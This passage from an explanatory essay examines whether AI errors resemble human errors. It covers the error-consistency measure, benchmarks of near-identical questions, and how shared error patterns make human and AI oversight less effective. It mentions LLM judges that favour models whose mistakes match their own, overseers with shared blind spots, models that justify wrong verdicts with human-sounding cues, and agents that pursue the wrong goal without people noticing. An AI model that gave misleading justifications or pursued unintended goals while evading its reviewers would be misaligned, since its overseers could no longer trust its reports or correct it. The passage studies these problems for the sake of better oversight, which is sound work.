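$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

and they divided the total by its highest possible value. The number α determines how much wrong answers matter. With α at 1, it describes a user who relies on the model whenever *b* is above 50%, and with α at 99, one who requires 99%.

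For the first user, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, scored lowest (0.466). For the second, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose for them.

The reversal is small, however. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so these figures mean that people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong. GPT-4's lead at the lower threshold may also have little to do with how well people predicted which questions it would get right. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance, whatever they had seen, would score 0.57 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.46 for one that is right 35% of the time. It is safer to conclude that people were overconfident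 in weak and strong models alike on questions the models got wrong. Nobody in the study chose where to use a model, because the deployment decisions were simulated from BERT's estimates.

### Newer models and nearly identical questions

All eight models are now obsolete. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt, and it got all four variants right four times in a row in 92.4% of families. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%.

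A model that fails one of these questions usually passes the other three, though a person who saw the failure would probably expect it to fail those too. Gemini 4 Carbon got a given question right four times in a row 93.8% of the time. If its failures were unrelated, it would pass all four questions in 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the families, and it actually did so in 80.5%. The other leading models were similar, and in most families that a model failed, it failed only one variant.

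Models and people also did badly on different kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, people's accuracy and the models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. The results therefore can't show how often such surprises occur in ordinary use.

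Some of the models' errors were more familiar. In 8% of wrong answers, a model gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. People made such errors too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

People seem to assume at first that a machine will behave as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on someone's behalf, and their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

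### Error consistency

To find out whether two observers fail on the same things, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of trials on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

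Two observers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of trials if their errors are unrelated, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they agree on 84% instead, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In 100 trials, they share 12 errors rather than the 4 expected by chance, and each makes 8 errors alone. A κ of 0 means that they share errors only as often as chance predicts, and a negative κ means that they share them less often.

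In 2020, κ between people and ResNet-50 was 0.068 on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, compared with 0.331 between two people. Vision models have since become more similar to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report these averages for distorted pictures that people saw for a fifth of a second:

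| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring helped because it removes fine detail that the human eye also misses in so brief a glimpse, but it also made OpenCLIP less accurate. A model that never erred would have a κ of 0, because it would share none of people's mistakes. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible κ on their test, 0.674, requires an accuracy of only 67%, so training a model to maximize κ would mean training it to make mistakes.

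The best recent models combine high accuracy with human-like errors on at least one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, showed 45 models 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average κ between two people (0.489). The top values were between 0.54 and 0.59, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. These estimates are rough because there were only 80 pictures and κ between individual people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Models that did well on this task were often unremarkable on the others, such as judging which of three colours differed most from the other two.

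### The case for errors people can foresee

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems built on the abilities behind human behaviour would "fail better", in ways people can anticipate and correct. The studies of people's expectations support this indirectly. If users assume that a machine will fail at what they find hard, they will be right more often about a machine that does. However, κ measures only whether a model fails where people fail, and none of these studies compared how well people predicted the errors of high-κ and low-κ models.

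Superficial resemblance to people could also make a model's errors harder to predict. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best models in June 2026 were about as accurate as adults in their twenties and thirties. Yet some models favoured one answer more strongly than any person did. They justified their verdicts with cues that a person might mention, but those cues matched the verdict even when it was wrong. A user given these reasons could easily conclude that the model looked at portraits as people do.

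### The case for errors the supervisor doesn't share

A supervisor who reviews an agent's work needs to be right where the agent is wrong. If both have an error rate of *e*, the share of cases in which both err is

$$e^2+\kappa e(1-e)$$

If *e* is 10% and errors are unrelated, the agent and supervisor both fail in 1% of cases. With the same *e* but κ at 0.5, they both fail in 5.5%. When there are only two possible answers, the supervisor approves the agent's mistake whenever both fail. Giving an agent more human-like biases could therefore make human supervision less effective, even if the agent's error rate stayed the same.

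The best evidence for this concerns AI supervisors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

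Using supervisors from different developers may not solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families lowered the correlation between two overseers' errors but did not remove their shared blind spot. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed the same variant in one family of spatial questions, while the other three variants caused little trouble.

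People and machines can also fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that mammogram lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. A supervisor who starts with different biases from the machine's may not keep them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people anchored on it and adopted the algorithm's pattern of judgment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that researchers have to measure whether a particular person's errors are independent of a particular machine's, and that a badly organized review can easily destroy that independence.

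The two arguments apply at different stages. Someone who must decide in advance where to use a system, and won't see most of its work, benefits from errors that are easy to foresee, while someone who reviews every output benefits more from errors unlike their own. A person could quickly spot many of the miscounts in *Humanity's First Exam* without having guessed that a model capable of advanced mathematics would make them. But people answered only 91% of the final benchmark's original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, so a human reviewer would also reject many correct answers.

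### Agents pursuing goals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. An agent with the wrong goal may take a long series of actions that each look sensible, and whether they are mistakes depends on what the designer wanted. A supervisor who saw the princess game as its thirty players did would find nothing wrong with an agent that went straight to the princess and missed the hidden rewards. But the same supervisor would be surprised if an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line, and could then correct it.

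A shared bias is most dangerous when the supervisor has to infer the goal from the same cues as the agent. A designer who wanted the agent to seek the hidden rewards knows that going to the princess is wrong, however natural it looks. But designers may share the agent's bias in another way, by failing to think of situations where its goal and theirs call for different actions.

People can watch an agent and still miss its errors. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 people encountered at least one operational error while using AI agents, and many didn't notice errors made by Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer. These were ordinary mistakes, and the study did not test whether people could detect that an agent had the wrong goal.

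*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) comes closer to the question of goals. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast how training a model towards one tendency would change its other tendencies. When they told it to assume that tendencies go together as they do in human psychology, its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.32, about the same as the roughly 0.34 it achieved with open-ended intuition. Thinking of the models as people was therefore somewhat informative but no better than intuition, at least for an AI forecaster. People can also predict the behaviour of agents that don't resemble them, as Brown and Young did when they predicted maze agents' preferences from their training history.

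An experiment on CoinRun could test both arguments. One group of people would watch an agent play ordinary levels and predict what it would do if the coin were moved. Another group would watch recordings of levels with moved coins and mark any mistakes. Only half of this second group would know the intended goal. Researchers could compare agents that have human-like priors with agents that don't, choosing agents that pursue the wrong goal equally often. If the priors made mistakes easier to predict but harder for the uninformed reviewers to spot, both arguments would be right.
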